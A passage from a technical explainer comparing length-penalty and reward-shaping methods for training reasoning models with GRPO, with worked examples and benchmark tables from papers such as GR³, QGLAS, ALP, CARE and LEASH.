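NVIDIA added a length term on nearly the same scale as Kimi k1.5's. Each reasoning chain gets a shortness score, from 1 for the shortest in the group to 0 for the longest. NVIDIA subtracts the group's average score from each one and adds half of the result to the reward. A second term, also weighted 0.5, does the same for the length of the final answer. Subtracting the average score keeps the average reward unchanged, but it has no effect on the advantages, because GRPO subtracts the group mean anyway.

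Kimi's reward withholds the bonus from wrong answers, but here every response gets its bonus regardless of quality. The table shows the reasoning-only adjustment for the four pieces of advice, which have the same lengths as in the running example. D is now the weakest of the four answers, though it isn't wrong.

| Response | Reasoning tokens | Score | Score minus mean | Adjustment | New reward | New reward minus mean |
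|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2,000 | 4.0 | +0.025 | +0.125 | 4.125 | +0.150 |
| B | 4,000 | 3.9 | −0.075 | −0.018 | 3.882 | −0.093 |
| C | 8,000 | 4.2 | +0.225 | −0.304 | 3.896 | −0.079 |
| D | 1,000 | 3.8 | −0.175 | +0.196 | 3.996 | +0.021 |

A, which is short and good, gets the highest reward, as intended. But C, the best answer, falls below the mean reward, so training makes it less likely, while D, the worst, rises above the mean and becomes more likely.

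The reversal happens because the scores are close. On a scale from 1 to 5, the adjustment for reasoning can change the gap between two responses by at most 0.5. The two adjustments together can change it by at most 1, so a response that leads by more than 1 point stays ahead. The circle of comparisons may well produce wider gaps than this example does.

NVIDIA also gives a bonus to responses that are both short and good. The response with the shortest reasoning in the group gets another 0.5 if its base reward is at or above the group's 80th percentile, roughly the top four in a group of 16. The response with the shortest final answer can earn a separate 0.5 under the same condition. In the example, D has the shortest reasoning but the lowest score, so it gets no bonus.

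The report argues that restricting the bonus to high-quality responses prevents the model from learning to give short, poor answers. This is true of the bonus, but the zero-sum adjustment has no such restriction and still favors D.

NVIDIA reports that verbosity fell by 30% during training without any loss of accuracy. The claim takes up one sentence, with no comparison run to show what the adjustment and the bonus each contributed. (A later model, Nemotron 3.5 Bolt, uses a cycle of penalties, which the next section describes.)

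### GR³ and multiplication

GR³, the method proposed in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, multiplies quality by a length factor:

reward = quality × 1 / (1 + α × length / average length in the group)

A response of average length keeps 1 / (1 + α) of its quality score, while a shorter one keeps more and a longer one keeps less. When quality is either 0 or 1, incorrect responses score 0 whatever their length, so length affects the score only for correct responses. The table shows the four responses at α = 0.33, the value the researchers used for maths, first with a verifier and then with graded scores between 0 and 1.

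| Response | Length factor | Verifier's mark | Reward | Graded quality | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (2,000 tokens) | 0.850 | 1 | 0.850 | 0.60 | 0.510 |
| B (4,000) | 0.740 | 1 | 0.740 | 0.58 | 0.429 |
| C (8,000) | 0.587 | 1 | 0.587 | 0.64 | 0.376 |
| D (1,000) | 0.919 | 0 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.515 |

With the verifier, D ranks last and C stays above the group mean of 0.544. With graded scores, the best answer ranks last and the worst first.

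The paper's argument for multiplication is that it weights the length term by quality, so a poor response gains little from being short. This holds if some responses in the group score near 0 and others near 1. In the graded group, the weights range only from 0.56 to 0.64, so every response gains about the same from being short, and the product behaves much like a plain sum.

The researchers therefore need a much smaller α for chat. They try several values early in training and keep the largest one that gives a top-scoring response of average length a non-negative advantage in at least 99.9% of groups. This gave 0.33 for maths and code, and 0.00133 for chat.

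They also discard groups in which every response has the top score, where this condition generally fails. With a verifier, this removes the groups in which length alone would determine the advantages. The filter removes little when scores are continuous, because a whole group almost never ties exactly.

### GR³'s results with verifiers

For the maths experiments, the researchers trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill models for 1,000 steps. Each cell gives the 7B model's accuracy and average number of tokens.

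| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4% / 13,213 | 39.4% / 14,032 | 89.8% / 6,385 | 92.1% / 3,994 |
| GRPO, correctness only | 57.1% / 11,079 | 44.7% / 12,540 | 90.3% / 7,256 | 92.1% / 5,006 |
| GR³ | 60.1% / 7,923 | 46.9% / 8,582 | 93.0% / 3,090 | 94.0% / 1,764 |

The model in the second row is the fair baseline, because it had the same training without the length factor. Compared with it, GR³ used 28% fewer tokens on AIME 2024 and 65% fewer on MATH-500, and it was more accurate on all four tests. The 1.5B model showed the same pattern, except for a loss of 0.3 points on AMC 2023. On code, the 7B model's responses were 32% shorter on LiveCodeBench and 56% shorter on MultiPL-E, while its scores fell by 0.8 and 0.2 points.

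*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* attributes the higher accuracy to shorter chains, in which the reward for a right answer reinforces fewer irrelevant tokens. The 16,384-token cap in training may also have contributed, since a policy with shorter chains hits the cap less often and gets credit for more of its right answers.

The paper also tests Arora and Zanette's sigmoid for 800 steps, where they had trained for 100. At α = 0.2, a 1.5B model trained this way scored 60.5% on MATH-500, compared with 88.7% for GR³, although the gap on AIME 2024 was less than three points. In one response, the sigmoid-trained model reduced its reasoning about rotating a complex number to a single wrong line.

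The paper attributes the problem to the sigmoid's division by the standard deviation of the lengths, which magnifies tiny differences once the responses to an easy problem become similar in length. GR³ divides by the mean length, which doesn't shrink as the lengths become similar. However, the comparison may be unfair to the sigmoid, because the experiments used the standard GRPO advantage, which divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. Arora and Zanette had dropped that division.

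### GR³'s results with a reward model

For chat, the researchers trained the non-reasoning versions of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on Skywork scores, so these results concern the length of answers rather than reasoning chains. Each cell shows an AI judge's score and the average token count.

| Model | Training | Arena-Hard-Auto | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | none | 66.6 / 1,139 | 40.1 / 737 |
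| Qwen3-4B | GRPO | 85.8 / 2,374 | 33.9 / 1,993 |
| Qwen3-4B | GR³ | 85.9 / 1,377 | 44.1 / 859 |
| Qwen3-8B | none | 77.2 / 1,171 | 50.2 / 778 |
| Qwen3-8B | GRPO | 90.6 / 2,343 | 53.5 / 1,670 |
| Qwen3-8B | GR³ | 92.8 / 1,178 | 55.8 / 765 |

Ordinary GRPO roughly doubled the length of the answers, while GR³ kept them close to their original length with equal or better scores. The 4B model trained with GRPO gained 19 points on Arena-Hard-Auto, which had no correction for length, but its length-corrected AlpacaEval score fell. Some of the Arena-Hard-Auto gain therefore probably came from verbosity.

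An α of 0.00133 can halve the length of an answer, even though at that value a response of twice the average length loses only about 0.0013 more than one of average length. During training, responses first grew longer and then shorter, which *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* describes as improving quality first and trimming afterwards.

The likely mechanism is the sigmoid function that converts raw scores into a quality between 0 and 1, based on how far a response beats a reference response. Early in training, an extra raw point might raise the quality from 0.50 to 0.73, and the length factor is negligible by comparison. Once responses beat the reference by six points, an extra point raises the quality only from 0.9975 to 0.9991. This gain of 0.0016 about equals the effect of doubling the length. GRPO's division by the standard deviation then magnifies both. The balance between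 quality and length therefore depends on the reference and the shape of the sigmoid as much as on α.

Other ways of combining the two rewards did worse in the paper's tests. A plain sum shortened responses rapidly and hurt the task reward at every weight the researchers tried. They also tried a gated penalty that applied only above a quality threshold. At every threshold, the task reward ended up below ordinary GRPO's, and responses became shorter than before training.

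### QGLAS and the sign of the advantage

In all these methods, length changes the reward before GRPO calculates the advantages. Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, reverse the order. Their method, Quality-Gated Length Advantage Shaping (QGLAS), first calculates every advantage from quality alone. It then adds a bonus to some of the positive ones:

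advantage = quality advantage + strength × shortness

Shortness is zero for any response with a zero or negative quality advantage. For responses with positive advantages, it measures how far each one falls below their average length, and it reaches its maximum of 1 when the response is at least 50% shorter than that average. Positive-advantage responses longer than the average get no bonus and no penalty. Shortness therefore cannot change a positive advantage to a negative one, or the reverse.

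QGLAS sets the strength of the length penalty by multiplying the gap between the group's highest score and its lower quartile by a number between 0.3 and 0.6. The number is high when the favored responses have almost the same score, and low when their scores cover most of the gap. Brevity therefore counts for more between two equally good answers than between a good one and an excellent one.

In the group scored 4.0, 3.9, 4.2 and 3.8, only A and C have positive advantages, and their average length is 5,000 tokens. A is 60% shorter than that, so its shortness is 1. The highest score is 0.325 above the lower quartile, and the multiplier works out at 0.415, so the strength is 0.135. (This is the version without division by the standard deviation, which the researchers used in their experiments.)

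| Response | From quality alone | With the zero-sum adjustment | With QGLAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.025 | +0.150 | +0.160 |
| B | −0.075 | −0.093 | −0.075 |
| C | +0.225 | −0.079 | +0.225 |
| D | −0.175 | +0.021 | −0.175 |

QGLAS raises A's advantage by almost the same amount as the zero-sum adjustment does. C keeps the highest advantage, and D's stays negative. The policy still learns to give shorter responses because training now favors A nearly as strongly as C.

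### How often the sign reverses

To find out how often reversals happen in practice, Weng and colleagues applied GR³ with α = 0.3 to groups of responses saved during training. They compared each response's advantage before and after the length factor was applied. Then they converted the graded scores to ones and zeros, using four cutoffs, and repeated the test on the same responses.

| Source of the scores | Reversed, graded scores | Reversed, ones and zeros |
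|---|---|---|
| Learned reward model | 5.08% | 0.10% |
| AI judge with a rubric | 18.56% | 0.15% |
| AI judge with an overall score | 11.54% | 0.66% |
| Average | 11.73% | 0.30% |

Reversals were nearly 40 times as common with graded scores. The responses and their lengths were the same in both columns, so the reward format must be the cause.

The 0.30% probably understates how often GR³ reverses advantages in training with a real verifier, and Weng and colleagues say their test doesn't reproduce such training. Three of their four cutoffs fixed the share of "right" answers at 25%, 50% or 75%. At 75%, GR³ with α = 0.3 gives a right answer a negative advantage only if it is at least about 2.4 times the average length. If 15 of 16 answers are right, 1.3 times is enough. Such groups become common as a policy improves.

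GR³'s calibration doesn't prevent reversals either. Its condition held in at least 99.9% of groups, but 5.08% of the advantages from the learned reward model still changed sign.

The researchers then tested whether reversals do harm. They retrained Qwen3-4B with GR³ and changed only the advantages whose sign the length factor had reversed. Unmodified GR³ kept 75.5% of the quality gain from training without length control. Setting the reversed advantages to zero raised this to 86.8%, correcting their sign gave 83.6%, and restoring their original values gave 80.0%, all at about the same length.

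Unmodified GR³ ranged from about 72% to 80% over three runs, so the smallest of these improvements could be due to chance. The largest is more convincing, but it closes less than half of the gap to QGLAS, which kept 102.0%.

### Quality kept at 30% compression

The main experiment compares three kinds of length control at nearly equal response lengths, about 30% below those from training on quality alone. Weng and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and the larger GLM-4.7-Flash on 13,000 open-ended prompts using Skywork scores. They tested the models on IFBench, which checks whether responses follow precise instructions, and on the hard-prompt and creative-writing parts of Arena-Hard-v2, where GPT-4.1 judged the answers. Token counts include the reasoning.

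| Model and training | IFBench | Hard prompts | Creative writing | Average | Tokens | Gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, none | 29.2 | 15.6 | 16.5 | 20.5 | 3,792 | – |
| Quality alone | 26.9 | 21.0 | 48.2 | 32.0 | 4,207 | 100% |
| GR³ | 25.1 | 17.1 | 45.5 | 29.2 | 2,824 | 75.5% |
| Nemotron's length terms | 24.8 | 20.1 | 42.5 | 29.1 | 2,877 | 74.9% |
| QGLAS | 26.0 | 20.4 | 50.5 | 32.3 | 2,845 | 102.0% |
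| GLM-4.7-Flash, none | 53.0 | 28.3 | 47.5 | 43.0 | 6,571 | – |
| Quality alone | 40.1 | 60.2 | 80.6 | 60.3 | 7,199 | 100% |
| GR³ | 36.6 | 50.0 | 78.8 | 55.1 | 4,780 | 70.2% |
| Nemotron's length terms | 37.3 | 49.2 | 77.9 | 54.8 | 4,935 | 68.3% |
| QGLAS | 39.0 | 59.3 | 81.8 | 60.0 | 4,904 | 98.4% |

The last column divides each method's improvement in the average by the improvement from training on quality alone. QGLAS kept 98.4% to 102.0% of that improvement, and the other two methods kept 68.3% to 75.5%. The Qwen3-4B figures average three training runs, and QGLAS beat both other methods by at least two points in every run. It also won when GPT-4.1 compared its answers with theirs directly, and a different judge ranked the methods in the same order.

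The comparison is less fair to GR³ than it looks, because it uses an α of 0.3, more than 200 times the value in GR³'s own chat experiments. The two values aren't directly comparable, though, because Weng and colleagues measured each score against the median of its group and used a gentler sigmoid, which keeps quality scores around 0.5 and well separated. At 0.1, the smallest α they used, GR³ kept 94.1% of the gain and shortened responses by 17.3%, while QGLAS at a mild setting kept 111.3% and shortened them by 13.8%.

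The Nemotron rows have a similar limitation. They use NVIDIA's length terms without the generative judge or the circle of comparisons. They also give these terms weights of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, which are proportionally larger than the original 0.5 on a scale from 1 to 5.

Preserving the signs only partly explains why QGLAS performs better. Using the same strength for every group still preserved all the signs but lowered the share of the gain kept to 82.0%. Moving the length bonus from the advantage back into the reward lowered it to 87.9%. Also giving bonuses to responses with negative advantages lowered it to 74.6%, the largest drop from any single change.

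QGLAS can still rank a shorter response above a slightly better one. With the learned reward model, it reordered 12.3% of the pairs of favored responses with the closest quality advantages and none of the pairs with the widest gaps.

It also can't shorten responses indefinitely. At a stronger setting that cut 46.0% of the tokens, it kept only 74.1% of the gain.

### What the average hides

"Gain kept" compares each method with training on quality alone, which itself made both models worse at following precise instructions. On IFBench, Qwen3-4B fell from 29.2 to 26.9 and GLM-4.7-Flash from 53.0 to 40.1. With QGLAS, both models scored about a point lower still. These drops are hard to see in the overall average because creative writing improved so much. For Qwen3-4B, the creative writing test accounts for 91% of the net gain.

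The reward model seems to be the cause. When Weng and colleagues replaced the Skywork scores with scores from an AI judge using a rubric, training on quality alone raised Qwen3-4B's IFBench score to 33.1, and QGLAS reached 33.4 with 28% fewer tokens. Creative writing improved much less with this judge, to about 29. The choice of reward model affected these scores far more than the choice between length-control methods.

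Length also accounts for some of the gain that QGLAS preserves. Arena-Hard-v2 can adjust its scores for the judge's tendency to favor longer answers. On hard prompts, training on quality alone improved Qwen3-4B by 5.4 points without the adjustment and by 1.6 points with it. With the adjustment, GR³ scored 14.1, below the untrained model's 15.0. QGLAS scored 17.3, slightly above the 16.6 from training on quality alone, though the margins of error overlap. The adjustment barely reduced the gains in creative writing.

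Weng and colleagues state that QGLAS takes the quality score as given, and that correcting a bad reward is a separate problem. If a reward model overrates padding and a padded response gets a positive advantage, QGLAS will never make it negative, because it preserves the sign. A method that reverses some signs might correct a few of those mistakes by accident. Both kinds of method measure length by token count, which can't distinguish padding from useful detail, though a learned model that scores brevity (covered in a later section) might be able to.

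## Adjusting the penalty to difficulty and training progress

A length penalty with a fixed weight applies equally to every training problem, so a weight high enough to trim easy answers can make the policy stop reasoning too early on hard ones. A fixed weight also becomes unsuitable as the model changes, because a penalty that removes padding early in training keeps favoring shorter responses after the padding is gone. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not to Think*, trained Qwen3-4B with a fixed linear penalty. Its responses at first got shorter without losing correctness, but their average length later rose again, mostly because wrong responses grew longer. *Mitigating Overthinking through Reasoning Shaping* (2025) describes a similar decline, in which the penalty comes to dominate the reward and accuracy gradually falls.

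Developers can vary the weight with the difficulty of each problem, let a constraint set it automatically, or change it on a schedule.

### Scaling the price by pass rate

The simplest measure of difficulty is the group's pass rate, which costs nothing extra because GRPO already samples the group. Xiang, Blagden and colleagues (2025), in *Just Enough Thinking*, use it in their Adaptive Length Penalty (ALP):

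reward = correctness − β × tokens × pass rate

The pass rate in this formula never falls below 1/K, where K is the number of responses in the group. At β = 0.0001, the penalty per token is 0.0001 on a problem that the policy always solves and 0.0000125 on one that it solves once in eight attempts. A correct 15,000-token response to the harder problem therefore loses 0.19, compared with 1.5 at the full rate.

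Xiang and colleagues actually used a far smaller β of 0.0000001, and at that size the rule behaves quite differently. In the group of four, A's advantage would exceed C's by only about 0.001 under standard GRPO. Without D, every answer is right, both β and the pass rate cancel, and A's advantage exceeds C's by 2.41. So if the training divided by the standard deviation, as standard GRPO does, ALP worked almost like a switch that turns on when every answer is right. (DDCA avoids this by applying the pass rate after normalization.)

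The penalty also reaches full size when every answer is wrong. Xiang and colleagues set the minimum of 1/K to keep the penalty small on unsolved problems, but the division cancels this, and the policy learns to give shorter wrong answers. A later section describes a training collapse with ALP.

Xiang and colleagues trained DeepScaleR-1.5B with ALP for 100 steps and report about 50% fewer tokens at similar accuracy. But they limited test responses to at most 4,096 tokens, which cuts off much of the original model's reasoning, so the comparison can't show whether ALP preserves the accuracy the original model reaches when its responses aren't cut off.

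He and colleagues allowed up to 16,384 tokens in their tests and found much smaller savings. Compared with GRPO trained on correctness alone, ALP used 5% fewer tokens on Qwen3-4B, 1% fewer on Qwen3-8B and 9% more on Qwen3-1.7B. ALP was slightly more accurate on all three models.

ALP uses more tokens on hard problems than on easy ones, as intended. Its responses to the hardest 30% of test problems were 5.35 times as long as those to the easiest 30%, compared with 2.41 times for the original model. But a model that Arora and Zanette trained with their sigmoid, which ignores the pass rate, reached a ratio of 4.57. Most of the difference in length between easy and hard problems therefore seems to appear without any explicit measure of difficulty.

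Pass rates from small groups are also noisy. If the policy solves a problem half the time, 29% of groups of eight will contain either two or fewer right answers or six or more. ALP's penalty per token is three times as high with six right answers as with two. Xiang and colleagues therefore advise using many samples. ALP also applies the full penalty to problems that are easy to get right but take a long calculation, and more samples can't fix that.

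### Penalizing only mastered problems

Li, Duo and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Chain of Thought Compression with One-Domain-to-All Generalization*, make the switch explicit. Their method, from Peking University and Xiaomi, applies a length penalty only if every response in the group is right:

reward = correctness − penalty, if every response is right
reward = correctness, otherwise

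The penalty is zero up to the group's median length and rises linearly to 1 at the longest response. If the policy samples only A, B and C, the median is 4,000 tokens, so A and B score 1 and C scores 0. Adding D removes the penalty, and all three correct answers score 1. The length includes the final answer, so moving reasoning there doesn't avoid the penalty.

The researchers trained MiMo-7B-RL, a reasoning model from Xiaomi, with eight responses per problem. They filled 10% of each batch with mastered problems and used the rest for ordinary training on correctness. The table shows how much response length and accuracy had fallen at four points in the run.

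| Training step | Reduction in length | Loss of accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 170 | 18.8% | 0.3 |
| 260 | 28.4% | 1.5 |
| 330 | 34.2% | 2.5 |
| 385 | 37.5% | 2.7 |

The paper reports 20–40% shorter responses with comparable or higher accuracy, but the large reductions in length and the higher accuracy come from different stages. Li, Duo and colleagues recommend following the compression stage with more training on correctness alone, which restored the accuracy and most of the length. MiMo-7B-RL gained about one point of accuracy, but its responses ended only 3% shorter than they began. Responses from a larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, were 10% shorter after one full loop of both stages. After a second loop, they were 3% shorter and the model was more than a point more accurate.

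More surprisingly, the shortening transferred to other subjects. The researchers trained the model only on maths, then tested a version that had lost three points on AIME.

| Benchmark | Subject | Change in score (points) | Change in length |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | maths | −1.7 | −31.7% |
| MATH-500 | maths | −0.8 | −41.6% |
| GPQA Diamond | science | −0.4 | −34.8% |
| MMLU-Redux | general knowledge | +1.1 | −33.4% |
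| IFEval | following instructions | +0.9 | −22.8% |
| LiveCodeBench | code | +3.7 | −31.8% |
| ZebraLogic | logic puzzles | −1.3 | −22.1% |

The gain on code arose because about 18% of the programs had previously run past the length limit and now fit within it. Outputs are still much shorter on every subject, which fits Wu and colleagues' idea of spillover between problems.

Transfer also means that the switch controls where the penalty applies but not where responses get shorter. AIME responses shortened by almost a third, although many AIME problems are far from mastered. (The very longest responses stayed near the length limit.)

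With enough compression training, accuracy collapsed in every experiment, and sooner when mastered problems made up more of the batch. The collapsed model gave a wrong answer immediately, with no reasoning. Li, Duo and colleagues suggest that the policy learned to fail because a group of wrong answers has zero advantage, while a long right answer in a mastered group has a negative one. That seems doubtful, because GRPO never compares responses across groups, and a wrong answer in a mixed group still gets a negative advantage. It's more likely that the shorter responses spread to problems the policy couldn't solve with so little reasoning. Once every answer to a problem is wrong, the group provides no training signal to restore accuracy.

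The median contributes to this because it falls as responses get shorter. No matter how concise a mastered group's responses are, about half are longer than the median and lose reward. The researchers therefore stop the compression stage when accuracy on held-out problems starts a sustained decline.

A problem can also look mastered by luck in a group of eight answers. If the policy solves a problem 80% of the time, all eight answers will be right in 17% of groups, and at a 90% solve rate this rises to 43%.

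*Stable Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Reasoning* (2025) relaxes the condition, applying the penalty when a group's share of correct answers is high enough. It reports chains 47.3% shorter and accuracy about 1.5% higher. In its experiments, accuracy was hard to maintain if too many groups in a batch carried the penalty, and chains collapsed quickly if the training problems were too easy.

### A length term that can change sign

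ALP penalizes length less on hard problems, on the assumption that longer reasoning helps there. He et al. tested this by sampling 64 responses per question from untrained Qwen3 models and comparing accuracy at different lengths. Length mattered mainly on questions that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, where accuracy peaked near the average length of the correct responses. On harder questions, accuracy was low at every length.

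This is weaker evidence against ALP than it may seem. It shows that the models' existing long responses don't solve hard questions, but training might teach a model to use the extra length better.

Their method, Contrastive Accuracy Reward Estimation (CARE), lets each group decide whether to reward or penalize length. It sorts the responses by length, splits them into a shorter and a longer half, and compares the accuracy of the halves:

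reward = correctness + d × length / maximum length

Here d is −1 if the shorter half is more accurate, +1 if the longer half is, and 0 if they tie. The length term cannot exceed 1, so a right answer never scores below a wrong one.

In the group of four, the shorter half is D and A, with one right answer, and the longer half is B and C, with two. So d is +1, and with a maximum of 8,192 tokens, C scores 1.98 and A scores 1.24. The policy learns to prefer C, the longest answer, although A is also correct and uses a quarter as many tokens. The comparison doesn't distinguish between a problem that needed long reasoning and a careless guess by D. Lowering the maximum to 6,144 tokens would cut C off and make it wrong, so each half would have one right answer and the length term would disappear.

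CARE also applies no pressure to shorten responses when every answer is right, the only case in which Li, Duo and colleagues apply it. It still produced shorter responses than plain GRPO. Each cell shows average accuracy and token count over MATH-500 and three recent competitions.

| Training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1% / 11,586 | 52.7% / 11,078 | 52.9% / 11,200 |
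| GRPO, correctness only | 41.2% / 9,049 | 54.8% / 7,767 | 58.6% / 8,371 |
| ALP | 42.3% / 9,862 | 54.9% / 7,389 | 58.8% / 8,292 |
| CARE | 43.8% / 8,154 | 57.4% / 6,907 | 59.6% / 7,707 |

The paper's headline result is that CARE cut Qwen3-4B's token use by 37% relative to the untrained model. Training on correctness alone cut it by 30%, and CARE used 11% fewer tokens than the model trained that way.

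The training limit of 6,144 tokens probably explains much of the shortening. Responses that exceed it count as wrong, which lowers the accuracy of the longer half and makes d negative. *Stabilizing Efficient Reasoning with Step-Level Advantage Selection* (2026) raises this problem for the whole field, since a model trained with a short limit may learn to prefer short outputs regardless of its length reward.

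The sign is unreliable in small groups. He and colleagues recalculated it using smaller samples from their groups of 16 responses. When the full group had a nonzero sign, samples of eight matched it about 74% of the time, and samples of four only 51%. They conclude that CARE is not sensitive to group size, citing overall agreement of 87–91% even with four responses. But that figure includes the many groups where the sign was zero, and the groups where the length term is active matter most to a developer.

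### Turning a length target into a price

A developer often knows how many tokens an answer can cost but not what λ will achieve it. In that case, it makes sense to state the length as a constraint:

maximize expected quality, subject to average length ≤ target

The standard way to solve such a problem is to add the constraint to the objective with a multiplier λ, which gives the Lagrangian:

quality − λ × (average length / target − 1)

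The expression in brackets is the violation, which is positive when responses are longer than the target on average and negative when they are shorter. For a fixed λ, this is the linear penalty with a coefficient of λ / target per token, plus a constant that doesn't affect training.

Training alternates between two steps. The policy update raises the Lagrangian, and the multiplier update lowers it. The derivative with respect to λ is minus the violation, so a downhill step adds the violation to λ:

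new λ = old λ + step size × (average length / target − 1)

λ can't go below zero. The price rises while responses are too long and falls when they are shorter than required. At the solution, either the average length equals the target or λ is zero, because a limit that the policy already meets doesn't need a price.

In *LEASH*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) apply this to reasoning models. For a 1.5B model, they used a target of 4,000 tokens, a starting λ of 0.1 and a step size of 0.005. The average lengths below are illustrative.

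| Average length | Violation | Change in λ | New λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,000 | +1.25 | +0.00625 | 0.10625 |
| 6,000 | +0.50 | +0.00250 | 0.10875 |
| 3,000 | −0.25 | −0.00125 | 0.10750 |

λ changes only slightly at each step, so its value depends more on hundreds of past steps than on the current one. If λ had climbed to 0.5 and responses then averaged 2,000 tokens, it would fall by 0.0025 per step and take 200 steps to reach zero. During those steps, the penalty would still favor shorter responses, even though the policy had already met the target. In the actual run, λ peaked around step 150 and approached zero around step 450, while the average length settled near 2,000 tokens, half the target.

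LEASH penalizes only tokens over the target, because the plain Lagrangian would reward the policy for answers far shorter than the target. It also clips the reward to the range from −1 to 1. A wrong answer already scores −1, so clipping exempts it from the length penalty, as a correctness gate would. With λ at 0.1, A and B score 1, C scores 0.9 and D scores −1.

LEASH divides by each group's standard deviation, so its controller, like ACOER's, can adjust the pressure to shorten responses only in groups with both right and wrong answers. For example, if the policy samples only A, B and C, their advantages are +0.71, +0.71 and −1.41 for any λ above zero. Li, Ma and colleagues removed problems that a 4B model always or never solved in four attempts, which makes mixed groups more common, at least early in training.

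### LEASH's results

The table gives averages over four maths competitions. The fixed-penalty runs kept λ at its starting value.

| Model | Training | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | none | 33.1% | 15,727 |
| | fixed penalty, target 4,000 | 31.5% | 6,635 |
| | LEASH, target 4,000 | 33.9% | 5,873 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | none | 75.5% | 19,553 |
| | fixed penalty, target 12,000 | 73.5% | 15,953 |
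| | LEASH, target 12,000 | 74.6% | 14,428 |
| | fixed penalty, target 8,000 | 69.9% | 12,072 |
| | LEASH, target 8,000 | 70.1% | 12,042 |

Only the 1.5B model achieved the 60% reduction in length that the paper's abstract reports for both models. With the looser target, the 4B model's responses became 26% shorter and its accuracy fell by about one point. The tighter target shortened its responses by 38% but lowered accuracy by 5.5 points.

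An adaptive λ clearly beat the fixed one in two of the three comparisons, but it made almost no difference with the 8,000-token target. In the 1.5B run, the adaptive λ rose well above its starting value, so part of its advantage may come from applying a stronger penalty than the fixed-penalty run did. A fairer test would compare LEASH with the best of several fixed values.

The results also show that choosing the target is difficult. On the test problems, 4,000 tokens is about a quarter of the 1.5B model's original average, and 8,000 is about 40% of the 4B model's. The 8,000-token target did more damage, even though it was milder relative to the model's original length. Li, Ma and colleagues suggest setting the target to a fraction of the original model's average length on training problems, or to the token budget available when the model is used, but neither guarantees that the problems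 are solvable in that many tokens.

A target can be too loose as well. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning in the Lens of Lagrangian Optimization*, trained a 1.5B model on maths, logic and science with a soft penalty on responses longer than 8,000 tokens. The penalty shortened the maths and logic responses, but the science responses, which already averaged about 6,500 tokens, barely changed.

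### A minimum accuracy instead of a maximum length

Gao and colleagues reverse the constraint:

minimize length, subject to accuracy ≥ C

The multiplier now applies to accuracy and rises when accuracy falls below the threshold C, which shifts training toward correct answers. An unrealistic threshold sacrifices only the savings in length, whereas an unrealistic target in LEASH reduces accuracy.

Performance-aware length update (PALU) replaces the gradual multiplier with two settings. Each problem has its own cap on response length, starting at about 16,000 tokens. If at least 80% of the responses to a problem were correct in the previous pass through the data, PALU lowers the cap. Otherwise, the cap returns to its maximum. The reward has no length term, so the only pressure to shorten responses comes from cutting off those that exceed the cap.

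In the main experiment, the cap drops by the difference in length between the longest and the median correct answer. If the policy samples A, B and C, the difference is 4,000 tokens, so the cap goes from 16,000 to 12,000, then 8,000, then 4,000. If C is still 8,000 tokens by then, it gets cut off, the pass rate falls to 67%, and the cap returns to 16,000. With D in the group, the pass rate is 75% from the start and the cap stays at 16,000.

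PALU shortened DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B's average response from 10,280 tokens to 3,537 over five benchmarks, while accuracy rose from 48.6% to 56.2%. In the same comparison, ALP reached 53.4% accuracy with 3,979 tokens. Some of PALU's accuracy gain must come from reinforcement learning in general, since this model had not been trained with it before. The comparison has no run trained on correctness alone. Accuracy fell on one benchmark, Minerva, from 26.0% to 24.2%.

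PALU handles problems near the 80% threshold poorly. With eight responses, the policy needs seven right answers to reach it, so a problem that it solves exactly 80% of the time will meet the threshold only about half the time, and the problem's cap will keep returning to the maximum. PALU also depends on right answers varying in length. If they are all equally long, the difference is zero and the cap doesn't change.

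### Delaying the penalty

A schedule needs no measure of difficulty. The simplest kind is the Kimi team's delayed penalty. The developer still has to decide when to start the penalty, because starting too early discourages exploration and starting late spends more compute on long responses.

Yuan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Shorten After You’re Right*, replace the fixed date with conditions. Their "lazy" penalty applies to a response only if:

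- its answer is right
- training accuracy has entered a period of stable improvement
- it exceeds the shortest right answer by more than a set tolerance

With an illustrative tolerance of 3,000 tokens, the penalty would apply to C but not to A or B. Once all the correct answers are within 3,000 tokens of the shortest, none of them loses any reward, so the pressure to shorten them stops. The median in Li, Duo and colleagues' method provides no such stopping point.

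On logic puzzles, the penalty cut response length by 40% and raised performance by 14 points. On maths, it cut response length by 33% without lowering performance. Both reductions are averages over all training steps, so they measure the computing saved during training, which was one of the aims. They don't directly give the length of the finished model's responses.

The shortest right answer can be a poor reference because it may be a lucky guess. If the reference comes from a single group of responses, the error affects only one update. *ExpThink* (2026) instead uses the shortest right answer to each problem from the whole of training as the target. The appeal is that this answer can be far shorter than the average response. Over about 55 steps of the paper's preliminary run, the average response fell only from 8,000 tokens to 6,300, while the shortest right answers so far averaged about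 900. But the target can only fall, so one lucky guess would make it unrealistic for that problem for the rest of the run.

Other methods tie the penalty to accuracy throughout training. According to the survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), Short-RL turns its penalty off if accuracy on a batch drops, and ASRR applies its penalty only after the policy reaches a target accuracy. Batch accuracy also depends on which problems are in the batch, so a harder batch can turn the penalty off even when the model hasn't gotten worse, and an easier one can hide a real decline.

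### Tightening and loosening in a cycle

NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt E4B 4GB* (2026) describes an alternating schedule. NVIDIA built the model, a small conversational assistant, by applying more reinforcement learning to Google's Gemma-4-E4B-it. As training progressed, both its reasoning and final answers became considerably longer.

NVIDIA first increased the group-relative penalties on reasoning and answer length for prompts scored by a generative reward model. For all other prompts, it instead turned off the filter that leaves cut-off responses out of the update, so the length limit acted as a penalty. The limit was 4,096 tokens for reasoning responses and 1,024 for other responses.

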